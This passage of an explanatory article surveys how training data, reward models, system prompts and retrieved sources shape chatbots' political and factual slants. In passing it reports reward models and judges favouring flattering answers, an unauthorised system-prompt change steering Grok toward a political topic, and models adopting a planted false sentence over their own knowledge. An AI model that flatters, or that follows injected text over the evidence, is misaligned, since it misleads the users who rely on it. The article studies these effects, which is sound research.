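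Waight and colleagues then used language models as judges to compare more chatbots. Osmonbekov reports that the judges found the Chinese answer more favourable 68.8 percent of the time for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6 percent for GPT-3.5, 84 percent for GPT-4o and 88.2 percent for Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4o judged OpenAI's models and Opus judged Anthropic's, which is not ideal, but the judge's figure for GPT-3.5 is close to the human one. All of these figures measure how often one answer was more favourable, not by how much, so a model with a slight but constant tilt could score higher than one that occasionally repeats propaganda outright.

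Questions written by researchers may not resemble what people really ask, so the fifth study took real users' questions from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and from the Chinese question-and-answer sites Baidu Zhidao and Zhihu. For the 822 political questions from WildChat, the judges found the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government nearly 75 percent of the time for Claude 3 Sonnet and around 68 percent for GPT-4o.

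The researchers in these audits changed only the language of the question, so the audits show that language affects the answer. But the answer may also reflect the newspapers, forums and conventions of politeness in that language, or later training the developer did in it, so the audits cannot isolate the effect of state media.

### Thirty-seven countries

In their sixth study, Waight and colleagues tested whether the same gap appears wherever a government controls the press. They chose 37 countries that each contain at least 70 percent of their language's speakers, so that one government could plausibly dominate the text in that language. They put 6,051 questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus in English and in the local language, and compared the results with each country's score on the World Press Freedom Index. For the countries with the worst scores, Claude 3 Sonnet's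 answers in the local language were more favourable to the government than its English answers 75 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for the countries with the best scores.

This is a correlation across countries, and countries without a free press differ from the others in many ways. Some of their languages have little text online, and models are generally worse at such languages. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' answers were most left-libertarian in English and more centrist or right-leaning in languages such as Turkish, Slovenian and Romanian. It lists translation wording, cultural assumptions in the training text and uneven language ability as possible causes.

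*Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) shows how hard these causes are to tell apart. It presented three models with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements about the war in Ukraine in each of 112 languages, and repeated every statement ten times. It then subtracted the average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements from the average agreement with the pro-Russian ones, giving a balance between −100 and 100, where a negative number favours Ukraine. The balance was −70.5 in Ukrainian and −45.0 in Russian, as one would expect if the models had absorbed each country's media. Yet the models favoured Ukraine even in Russian, although the Russian state controls most of the country's press. The weakest preference for Ukraine, −27.3, was in Sango, the national language of the Central African Republic. Sango has so little text online that this result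 may reflect a poor grasp of the language rather than greater sympathy for Russia.

The choice of question also seems to matter. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) asked four models to judge pairs of countries and found no significant change in the overall pattern when the language changed. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) studied models that take images as well as text. It found framing in line with the Chinese state's in 16 percent of answers to Chinese prompts and 6 percent of answers to English ones, and every model it tested showed more of this framing in Chinese. A model's tone in an open-ended answer may change with the language even when its choice between two countries does not.

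### Newer models

The *Nature* paper was in review for almost a year and a half, and by the time it appeared the companies had retired nearly all the models in it. The researchers repeated the audits on newer models and published the results on the companion website. *Model Audit* covers nine models: GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and V4 Pro, and Grok 4 and 4.3. All nine were more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The comparison across countries also showed the same pattern as before.

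The method changed in ways that make the old and new figures hard to compare. A panel of six models replaced the single judge, which eases the concern about a model judging its own maker's answers. The researchers also dropped every question that a model refused in either language. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro each refused more than a fifth of the questions, so their results cover only the questions they answered in both languages. The newer models also completed more of the memorised state phrases, but they were given a system prompt telling them to continue the text directly and were allowed longer replies, which may account for some of the increase.

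DeepSeek V4 Pro exposes a weakness in comparing languages. Its Chinese answers won only 59 percent of comparisons, which makes it look like one of the less slanted models. In fact its English answers were already strongly favourable to Beijing, so there was little room for a gap. To correct for this, the researchers compared models with each other as well, and gave each combination of model and language a score. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise contests into a ranking, the scores *a* and *b* of two entries predict how often the first one wins:

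P(first answer is more favourable) = a / (a + b)

*Model Audit* reports that V4 Pro's odds of giving the answer more favourable to China were about 40 times those of the average model, in both languages. With *a* = 40 and *b* = 1, V4 Pro would give the more favourable answer in about 98 percent of comparisons with an average model. Its developer, DeepSeek, is a Chinese company, but these figures can't show whether the slant comes from the model's training text or from later decisions about how it should answer.

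### Training data or later training?

The same doubt applies to the American models. The main evidence for a different explanation comes from *It's the humans, not the data* (2026), which compared models from seven families before and after post-training. Most had only weak preferences between countries before post-training and much stronger ones afterwards. In Alibaba's Qwen, for example, the spread between countries grew from 3.9 to 30.3 percentage points. On questions asked in English, post-training moved all three Western families against China and three of the four Chinese families towards it.

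This suggests that the gap could arise without any state media in the training data. If post-training in English makes a Western model more critical of China, and only part of that change carries over to Chinese, the Chinese answers will look favourable by comparison. Such a change would be specific to China, so the near-even result for other countries in the *Nature* paper doesn't rule out this explanation.

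The evidence is mixed. In *It's the humans, not the data*, five of the seven model families became more favourable to China after post-training when the prompts were in Chinese instead of English, but this difference was not statistically distinguishable from the trend in the models before post-training. If the difference was already there, it more likely came from pretraining. Weak preferences in a pretrained model are also hard to interpret, because the model has not yet learned to answer questions and may reply almost at random.

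A model can also refuse to criticise governments without having learned their messages in training. Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's content decisions, asked ten commercial models to write political criticism. According to Osmonbekov, the models refused 34 percent of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14 percent of requests about freer ones. When Gemini 3 Pro refused to criticise the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, its reasoning nearly always mentioned criminal restrictions or laws against insulting the monarch.

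Together, the studies make it likely that state media contribute to the difference between Chinese and English answers. The retraining experiment shows that state media text can have this effect, and the other studies show that the training corpora contain such text and that commercial models have learned some of it. The size of the contribution is unknown. To measure it, a developer would have to train the same model with and without the state media text, then give both versions identical post-training.

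### Slants without a government behind them

The pattern may extend to ordinary political opinion. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) examined the published training data of open models, including OLMo 3. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by factors of 1.6 to 6.2. The documents' positions on policy issues correlated strongly with those of the pretrained model (0.91). For the first stage of post-training, the correlation between the data and the resulting model was 0.96.

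In the political study, most of the agreement between data and answers was already present before post-training, which is the opposite of what *It's the humans, not the data* found for preferences between countries. Both results could hold if people constantly argue online about welfare and taxes but rarely rank France against China, so that pretraining largely determines a model's answers on policy but not its preferences between countries. The political study is weaker evidence for a link between corpus and answers than the retraining of Llama 2, because it covers only eight policy issues and examined existing models without changing their data.

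Some developers already act on the assumption that a slanted corpus produces slanted answers. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model for European languages whose developers filter Russian state propaganda out of its training data. They also filter Russian-language text by topic, because Russian law suppresses one side of some debates even on websites that the state doesn't run. They argue that on subjects such as LGBT rights, the apparent consensus in Russian web text reflects the legal risk of disagreeing. Filtering can reduce the weight of the permitted side, but it can't recover views that people never published.

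## What do later training and standing instructions change?

A developer can use post-training to change which claims a model puts first without changing the pretraining data. Post-training also uses far less text. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* reports that the main pretraining collection for the open model OLMo 3 is 4.05 terabytes, while the example answers used in post-training are 3 gigabytes, less than a thousandth as much. Most of what an assistant can state about coffee therefore probably comes from pretraining, while post-training affects which parts the assistant uses.

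### Example answers and ratings

Post-training usually begins with example answers. The model learns to predict each token in them, under the same penalty as in pretraining, but the examples contain claims in different proportions. In the earlier example, claim X (moderate coffee drinking looks safe) outnumbered claim Y (heavy coffee drinking carries a risk) by four to one. The model could already state Y, and if most of the example answers about health open with a warning, it will learn to favour Y.

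*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes the usual method for the next stage of training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators rank several answers to the same prompt, and the developer uses the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which scores any answer. Further training then makes the chatbot more likely to give high-scoring answers.

Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula, *a*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* and *b* are exp(score) for the two answers. If one answer scores 1 point more than another, raters should prefer it in e/(e + 1), or about 73 percent, of comparisons.

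### How a reward changes the odds

A developer who simply maximised the score could end up with a model that repeats whatever the reward model happens to overrate. The training therefore usually includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and maximises:

average reward − β × drift

The drift is the average of log(new probability / starting probability) over the new model's answers, and β sets how much the drift costs. At the best solution, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total, so reward − β log(new probability / starting probability) must be the same for every answer. Rearranging this gives a standard result, which *EXACT* (2026) credits to Rafailov and colleagues:

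new probability = starting probability × exp(reward/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes all the new probabilities add up to 1.

If claims X and Y have starting probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and rewards of 0 and 1, and β is 0.5, then multiplying each probability by exp(reward/β) leaves X at 0.8 and raises Y to 0.2 × exp(2), or about 1.48. Dividing by their sum gives Y a new probability of about 65 percent. The table compares this result with leaving the model unchanged and with making it always state Y.

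| Answers that state Y | Average reward | β × drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 65% | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

A claim that is four times as common in pretraining can become less likely than an alternative that raters prefer in 73 percent of comparisons. The result depends heavily on β. The alternative would reach only 40 percent with β at 1, but 93 percent with β at 0.25.

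An answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero, whatever its reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that even when β is close to zero, training only concentrates probability on the best-scoring answers that the starting model could already give. In this sense, the ratings change emphasis without adding facts. But language models give almost any text some tiny probability, so a large enough reward could make a rare falsehood common. In practice, many methods only approximate this objective, according to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026).

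### What earns a high score

Raters seem to like familiar wording. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public collection of ratings. Both answers in each pair had the same mark for correctness, but raters tended to find the one with the higher probability under a pretrained model more helpful. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias and describe it as follows:

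reward = true usefulness + α × log(starting probability)

They estimated α at 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B as the pretrained model and at 0.65 using GLM 4.5. With this reward, the earlier formula raises each starting probability to the power of 1 + α/β, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature. If α is 0.57 and β is 0.5, the power is 2.14. If raters find X and Y equally useful, X's share rises from 80 to 95 percent. If Y keeps its advantage of 1 in true usefulness, its share reaches only 28 percent instead of 65.

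These percentages are illustrative, because α comes from one rating scale and developers choose different values of β. The answers in each pair were matched for correctness but may differ in other ways, so some of the more familiar ones may have received higher ratings because they were clearer.

Typicality bias could help explain why post-training made models give their top answer so much more often in Parikh's test. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports an even stronger narrowing. When a prompt called for an even spread of options, the models picked the same one in more than 94 percent of calls. The gap in log-probability between two options sometimes exceeded 14, which makes one over a million times as probable as the other. The researchers link this to post-training, but that doesn't show that typicality bias caused it.

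The models may still have learned the wider range. When Zhang and colleagues asked for the name of a US state, the answer was usually California or Texas. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4 to give states with their probabilities, its figures were close to the states' frequencies in RedPajama, a public training collection. Asking for probabilities may not be necessary, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports about as much variety from simply asking for many answers.

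Reward models can also give higher scores to features that people don't prefer. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to make them longer, more technical, more flattering, vaguer or more like a list, while trying to keep everything else the same. They compared the choices of human raters with those of four open reward models and three commercial models acting as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). Overall, the models' choices differed from the human majority's 39.4 percent of the time. The commercial models chose the flattering version in roughly 75 to 85 percent of cases, while people chose it about half the time.

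The most worrying result for what answers emphasize is that the reward models' preferences on vagueness differed from people's more than half the time. In one of the study's examples, the vague answer is that exercise helps with weight, supports health and improves well-being, and the specific answer is that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers the risk of diabetes. A reward model that favors vague answers could train an assistant to say that coffee affects the heart in many ways and leave out the finding about two or three cups.

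*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, also warns that the beginning of an answer disproportionately affects ratings. Training on such ratings therefore rewards an appealing first sentence more than a careful last one. Caveats have another disadvantage. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found expressions of uncertainty in 5.02 percent of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47 percent of those they chose. The difference is small, but a low β could magnify it. Raters also slightly preferred plain statements to emphatic ones, so they seem to have disliked hedging more than they liked confidence.

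Developers know about many of these biases and try to correct them, sometimes with side effects. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that an older reward model still favoured long answers, while newer ones could overcorrect by penalising length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that suppressing a preference for length can lead a reward model to favour flattery and confident wording instead. The preferences of reward models from 2024 may therefore not carry over to today's assistants.

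### Written rules and system prompts

Developers also write down how their models should behave. OpenAI calls its published rules the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its document a constitution. Anthropic says its constitution plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour, though the behaviour may fall short of it. Rules used in training can affect an answer through the model's parameters, even when their text isn't in the context.

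OpenAI wants its models to follow a chain of command that combines the Model Spec with instructions from the company, developers and users. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a post on the blog thezvi, lists "Assume an objective point of view" as a user-level rule, meaning a default that the user can change. A user who asks only for the case against coffee can therefore get a one-sided answer without the model breaking the rules.

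Anthropic wants Claude to lean towards balanced information on political questions, avoid unsolicited political opinions, and be accurate and comprehensive on every topic. Fortune (2025) reports that the company put similar guidelines into Claude's system prompt, including that it should use neutral terminology and be able to pass an "Ideological Turing Test" by describing a view as convincingly as its supporters would. These guidelines don't specify how much space each side should get when the evidence favours one of them.

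A change to the system prompt takes effect without training. On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) describes one such reply to a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorized change to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic". According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), xAI said the change had bypassed its review process, and promised further checks.

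Two months later, xAI removed another directive after Grok started calling itself "MechaHitler". In Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics, says that changes to Grok appeared to have encouraged it to reproduce toxic content, and notes that such models first learn from unfiltered online data. If he is right, the directive made Grok more likely to use material it had already learned, much as a reward does in training.

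But instructions don't always override post-training. *It's the humans, not the data* asked Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 which of two countries had acted more justifiably in a dispute. The average odds in favour of China were about 22 to 1. A system prompt telling the model to answer as neutrally as possible reduced them to about 4 to 1.

### How developers test for slant

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking grades the answers from 0 to 1, where lower is better, for five kinds of bias:

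- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than the others without being asked to
- refusing to engage without a valid reason

In the fourth kind, which OpenAI calls asymmetric coverage, an answer emphasises one side through what it includes, though every statement in it may be true. This was among the three most common kinds of bias in the results. GPT-5's bias scores were about 30 percent lower than those of GPT-4o and o3, and all the models did worse on charged questions, especially liberal ones.

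OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. This figure is a poor measure of bias in its political answers, because most conversations aren't about politics. The test leaves out web search, so it can't detect a slant in which sources the chatbot finds.

To measure even-handedness, Anthropic grades pairs of answers to matching requests from opposite political sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94 percent, according to Fortune. Claude did the main grading, so Anthropic had GPT-5 grade the answers to a sample of 250 prompts as a check. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders differed most over Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

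Both companies therefore rely heavily on their own models to apply their own definitions of balance. A grader from another company helps, but it may share their blind spots. Two answers can also be symmetrical and still give a weak argument as much room as a strong one, so a high score for even-handedness doesn't show that each claim got the weight its evidence deserved.

### Telling the causes apart

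Outsiders often have to guess where a slant in a commercial chatbot's answers came from. When Grok suddenly began bringing up South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, the pattern suggested that its instructions had been changed, which xAI then confirmed. Around the same time, Grok questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust death toll. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether the same change was responsible. Outsiders couldn't determine this from the answer alone.

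An open model allows a better test, because many developers release both the base version (before post-training) and the assistant. Suppose a researcher asks each version about coffee hundreds of times. The base version states Y in 20 percent of its answers, and the assistant states it in 65 percent without a system prompt and 90 percent with one. The odds of Y go from 0.25 to about 1.9 and then to 9, so post-training multiplied them by about 7.4 and the system prompt by about 4.8. If the reward formula describes the training, the first factor equals exp(reward advantage/β). The researcher can then calculate that the reward advantage was about twice β, but can't determine either value.

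Such comparisons produced the conflicting results described earlier, in which preferences between countries mostly appeared after post-training but positions on policy were largely there before it. In *It's the humans, not the data*, Qwen's assistant version preferred invented countries with Chinese-sounding names to ones with English-sounding names, so its preference can't depend only on remembered facts about China. In OLMo 3, the example answers were politically further left than the pretraining text, but according to *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* later training mostly strengthened existing positions.

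*Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) found small or moderate changes in Llama 3.1's and OLMo's answers to most questions, but a few answers reversed, including Llama's on stay-at-home parenting.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) studied cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement, by swapping the example answers used to train different pretrained models. The models' patterns of bias still depended more on the pretrained model than on the examples. This is better causal evidence than a before-and-after comparison, but the study varied only the example answers and not the ratings.

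Base versions are still hard to test. In the test on countries, Mistral's base version gave almost no probability to either permitted answer, so its apparent neutrality is weak evidence. GLM 4's supposed base version had strong preferences, perhaps because its developer had already included example conversations in its training.

*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) cites research in which models showed little racial prejudice when a prompt named a person's race but substantial bias when the person's dialect implied it, particularly after training on human feedback. A researcher who compared models using only prompts that named race could wrongly conclude that post-training had removed the bias.

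Post-training can also change how strongly a model reacts to its context. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) found that cues such as an answer suggested by the user swayed the assistant versions of models but almost never the base versions. A user who asks why coffee is bad for the heart may therefore get a more negative answer from an assistant than from its base version, even if both would answer a neutral question the same way.

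## How does a model weigh the sources it retrieves?

When a chatbot searches the web, its answer depends on which documents reach the context and how the model uses them. Both steps can favour some sources for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the evidence.

### From question to context

According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries, reads the results and may then send more specific ones. In OpenAI's example, a researcher asks about the latest drugs that target CCR8 for cancer. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then for "CHS-114 conference 2025", although the researcher never mentioned CHS-114.

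The rewriting can also draw on the user's approximate location and saved memories. If a user has told ChatGPT that they are vegan and asks for restaurants, it may search for vegan restaurants. Two people who ask the same question about coffee could therefore get different documents if one has mentioned having high blood pressure.

The search software then ranks the pages it finds. OpenAI says ChatGPT's ranking uses multiple factors meant to help users find relevant, reliable information, but it doesn't list them or say how much each one counts. Many systems place only selected passages in the context, which may include a study's main result but omit its limitations. Retrieving more text only partly solves this problem. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that wider retrieval dilutes the useful information, and that models make effective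 use of much less context than they can nominally read.

These losses compound. Suppose, for example, that the large cohort study on coffee has an 80 percent chance of appearing in the search results, then a 50 percent chance of ranking high enough for the system to use it, and then a 50 percent chance that the selected passage includes the finding about two or three cups. The finding reaches the context in only 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20 percent, of searches. In the other 80 percent, it can't influence the answer through the context, however good the study is, though the model may still know it from training. A leave-one-out test can't detect this loss because it can only remove documents that are in the context.

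The order of the surviving passages can also affect the answer. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested 13 models on invented scenarios in which sources disagree. Changing the order of the reports shifted the choices of Qwen3.5-27B by 43.7 percentage points, and those of InternVL3.5-14B by 39.4 points in the opposite direction. The shift was 13.8 points for GPT-5.4, 2.3 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.2 for GPT-6 Sol. Some recent models seem largely unaffected by order, at least in short texts like these.

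### Governments, newspapers and individuals

When two documents in the context conflict, the model may favour one because of who published it. Schuster, Gautam and Markert tested this in *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) with 13 open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. They wrote 7,440 pairs of conflicting claims about fictional people, buildings, events and other subjects. Each pair was two tables that differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality. The sources included government registries, newspapers, named individuals and social media users such as @GrantedMortal7505. These were also fictional, so the models could not have learned anything about them in training.

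The models had to choose between the two versions, A and B. Schuster and colleagues recorded the probability of A without any sources, then named a source for each table and recorded it again:

source preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

If A's probability rises from 0.50 to 0.62 when a government registry supports A and a social media user supports B, the model's preference for the registry is 12 percentage points. Subtracting the initial 0.50 removes any preference the model already had for one of the answers. The researchers also presented every pair in both orders, because many models favour an option based on whether it comes first or second.

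All 13 models preferred claims with a named source to claims without one. Overall, they ranked governments first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven models preferred both governments and newspapers to both individuals and social media users. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers, while a person's age, gender or academic title had only weak effects. When also given the option of saying that the question couldn't be answered, most models rarely chose it, even though nothing in the tables could settle the conflict.

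Schuster and colleagues also asked the models which of two sources was more credible, without any conflicting claims. They compared stated and actual preferences in 195 cases (15 contrasts for each of 13 models). The stated preference was stronger than the actual one and in the same direction in 139 cases, and in the opposite direction in 38, or about one in five. Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, for example, favoured claims from younger people but rated older people as more credible when asked. A user who asks a chatbot which sources it trusts may therefore get a more clear-cut ranking than the one that affects its answers.

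### Repetition against authority

The models' preference for government sources was easy to overturn. Schuster and colleagues set one government source against social media in three ways and measured how far each arrangement shifted the models' preferences from their baseline.

| How the social media claim appeared | Average change, in points | Source the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| In two identical tables from two different users | 33.90 | Social media |
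| In one table that named both users | 6.17 | Government |
| In two identical tables from the same user | 30.04 | Social media |

Naming a second user changed little if the table appeared only once, but a second copy of the table reversed the preference even when it came from the same user. The second user should have mattered more, because a second witness may add some evidence while a second copy adds none. Repeated claims with no source also tended to beat a government source.

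The researchers then told the models to assess the credibility of the sources and added, "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." This weakened the effect but in most cases did not restore the original ranking.

Further training worked better. Schuster and colleagues used the original Gemma 3 4B as a "teacher" and trained a copy of it, the "student", to match the teacher's probabilities for tables without repetition. The student had to match them even when its own context contained a repeated table:

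penalty = 0.2 × D(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher, student with repetition)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The training, together with an instruction to consider credibility, reduced the effect of repetition from 33.2 to 7.2 points in conflicts between government and social media. In conflicts between a government source and an unattributed claim, it reduced the effect by 79.2 percent and kept 72.5 percent of the model's original preference. The training used only newspapers and individuals as sources, so what the student learned carried over to other kinds.

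The remedy has been tested on only one small model, with the same kind of tables. The researchers acknowledge that simply deleting duplicates would also have worked there. On the web, though, copies of a claim often differ in wording, and software that deletes them without regard to source might keep the one from the least reliable source.

### Track records and independent evidence

Newer models may be better at recognising when a repeated report adds nothing. In Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, Qwen3.5-27B's choices changed by only 2.0 percentage points when a report was repeated, 5.7 points when a second person passed on the same observation, and 58.7 points when that person reported a separate observation. This order is much more sensible than the one in the table above. But these scenarios state which observation each report came from, and the earlier tables did not, so the improvement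 may come from that added information rather than from the model.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a source's past accuracy affects a model's choices. In each scenario, one source had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The two sources now disagreed about which of two claims was true. The researchers swapped the two records and measured how far the model's choices shifted. In a separate request, they asked the model which source had the better record.

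| Model | Identified the better record | Shift when the records changed places, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 |

All five models could identify the better source, but only some used this information. Suppose the records reflect each source's true accuracy, the sources make mistakes independently, and the two claims are equally likely beforehand. The probability that the first source is right and the second wrong is 7/8 × 1/2, and the probability of the reverse is 1/8 × 1/2, so the evidence favours the first source by seven to one. A model that has to choose should therefore pick the source with the better record every time, as GPT-6 Sol did.

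Instructions had more effect here than in the work on repetition. When the researchers restated the relevant facts before asking for a choice, the effect of the track records on Qwen3.5-27B rose from 1.0 to 25.6 points. Organising the facts by source made little further difference, but adding an explicit principle for weighing evidence raised the effect to 64.4 points. The records hardly affected the smaller Qwen3.5-9B in any version.

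### Statistics that look rigorous

A source can also gain influence by sounding analytical. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models a workplace conversation in which four sources offered estimates of the same quantity. They measured how far one source pulled the model's estimate away from the others:

pull = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (source's estimate − average of the other sources)

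Pull measures how far the model's estimate moved from the other sources' figure (0) to the dissenting one (1). In one conversation, the other sources put customer retention at about 82 percent, while an analyst put it at 49 percent with a 95 percent confidence interval of 48.97 to 49.03. A sample of 2,400 should give an interval about 4 points wide, not 0.06. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged the interval as suspicious in its reasoning but still estimated 52 to 55 percent, a pull of 0.82 to 0.91.

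Across the six models, adding impossible statistics to a plausible method increased a claim's influence about 74 percent as much as adding valid statistics did. The models usually noticed the impossible interval when they reviewed the claim by itself, so they had the knowledge to catch the error but often didn't use it when combining sources. They were much worse at spotting a subtler statistical error in a marketing example, even when they reviewed that claim by itself.

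Pradhan and Goley conclude that instructions to check the statistics produce blanket scepticism, because they also reduce the pull of valid figures. That seems too strong for Claude Opus 4.5. Asking it to check whether the statistics were consistent reduced the pull of impossible figures by 0.24 and that of valid ones by only 0.05. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the reductions were 0.15 and 0.17, which fits their conclusion much better.

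### Familiar outlets and brands

A model may have learned the reputations of real sources. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested whether 12 models, including GPT-4.1 Mini and several small open models, preferred some news outlets, research journals and shopping sites over others. They gave the models pairs of news stories with the same meaning, labelled them with different outlets and asked which had the higher journalistic standards. A model that judged only the content would have no reason to favour either outlet. Larger models tended to have stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences largely agreed with each other.

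Some of these preferences were sensible. Models chose papers labelled with the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 percent of the time when the subject was health, but 19 percent when it was computer vision. Other preferences depended on superficial details. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80 percent of comparisons when the label gave its full name, but in 53 percent when it gave its X handle. Some models also treated a source's age differently depending on whether the label gave its age in years or its founding date.

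Khan and colleagues then used real coverage of 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that collects articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The models had to choose one of three articles about each event. Showing the outlets' names substantially changed the models' choices, and so did swapping the names without changing the text. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and they still tended to choose articles labelled with those outlets' names when the text came from a right-leaning outlet. Researchers who looked only at the chosen articles could therefore mistake a preference for certain publishers for a preference for certain opinions.

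Telling the models not to favour any source did little to reduce their preference for some sources, and sometimes strengthened it. Instructions to look for something specific worked better. In a separate test with sellers on Amazon, GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest offer 48.4 percent of the time without guidance and 70 percent of the time when told to prioritise price.

### Source preferences in live searches

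When a model prefers a source in a real search, that source may have better content. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate the effect of the source from the effect of its content. It studied 12 agents, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Agents are models that issue their own searches and choose among the results. The agents handled 4,822 requests for products, hotels and research papers, and each search returned up to ten results with a title, some content and a web address.

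A separate model, which could not see the sources, judged which of the user's requirements each result met. Song and colleagues then compared results that met the same requirements. They also rotated every list so that each result appeared once in each position. To score the sources, they extended the Bradley–Terry formula to allow for ties, in which an agent selects both results or neither:

preference score = (a − 1) / (a + 1 + ν√a)

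Here *a* is the strength of a source, 1 is the strength of an average source, and ν (the Greek letter nu) reflects how common ties are. If ν were 2, a source with a strength of 2 would score about 0.17, meaning that agents select its results about 17 percentage points more often than those of an average source.

All 12 agents preferred Walmart, by 11 to 25 points. Ten preferred Booking.com, and half avoided Expedia. These preferences could outweigh the user's requirements. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one result met exactly one fewer requirement than the other and the agent chose only one. When the worse result came from a source the agent preferred and the better result from one it avoided, a typical agent chose the worse result 68 percent of the time. It did so 19 percent of the time when both sources were neutral, and 2 percent when the sources were reversed.

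The 68 percent figure doesn't prove that the source's name caused the choice, because the results could differ in ways that the list of requirements missed. The researchers therefore swapped only the sources within pairs of results. GPT-5.6 Luna chose the same product 27.0 percentage points more often when it appeared to come from a preferred shop, and Llama 4 Maverick did so 64.7 points more often. The effect was smaller for research papers, between 8.8 and 21.4 points depending on the agent. Hiding the sources weakened the preferences but didn't remove them, so part of the pattern in real searches probably comes from the content.

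Agents also seem to infer missing information from the source. When a request specified a price but the results didn't give one, some agents reasoned that a preferred shop is usually cheap. This may be a fair guess, since a shop's reputation is a kind of evidence. When the same suitable price was added to both products, all five models tested chose the preferred shop less often, by 2.8 percentage points for Qwen3.5-27B and 28.3 for Tulu 3 8B. Telling the agents that the web address had no relation to the price made almost no difference.

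### Documents against parametric knowledge

A retrieved document may also contradict what the model learned in training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested this conflict with 450 factual questions, such as who directed a particular film. When a sentence naming the wrong person came before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the wrong name 99.1 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 98.4 percent.

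The models followed the contradicting sentence less often if they had already answered the question. When the conversation contained the model's original answer and the user then presented the sentence as a new source, Claude followed it 85.1 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0 percent. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to parametric knowledge that the first answer activated and that then competes with the document. The models may also tend to stay consistent with text already in the conversation, which now included their first answer.

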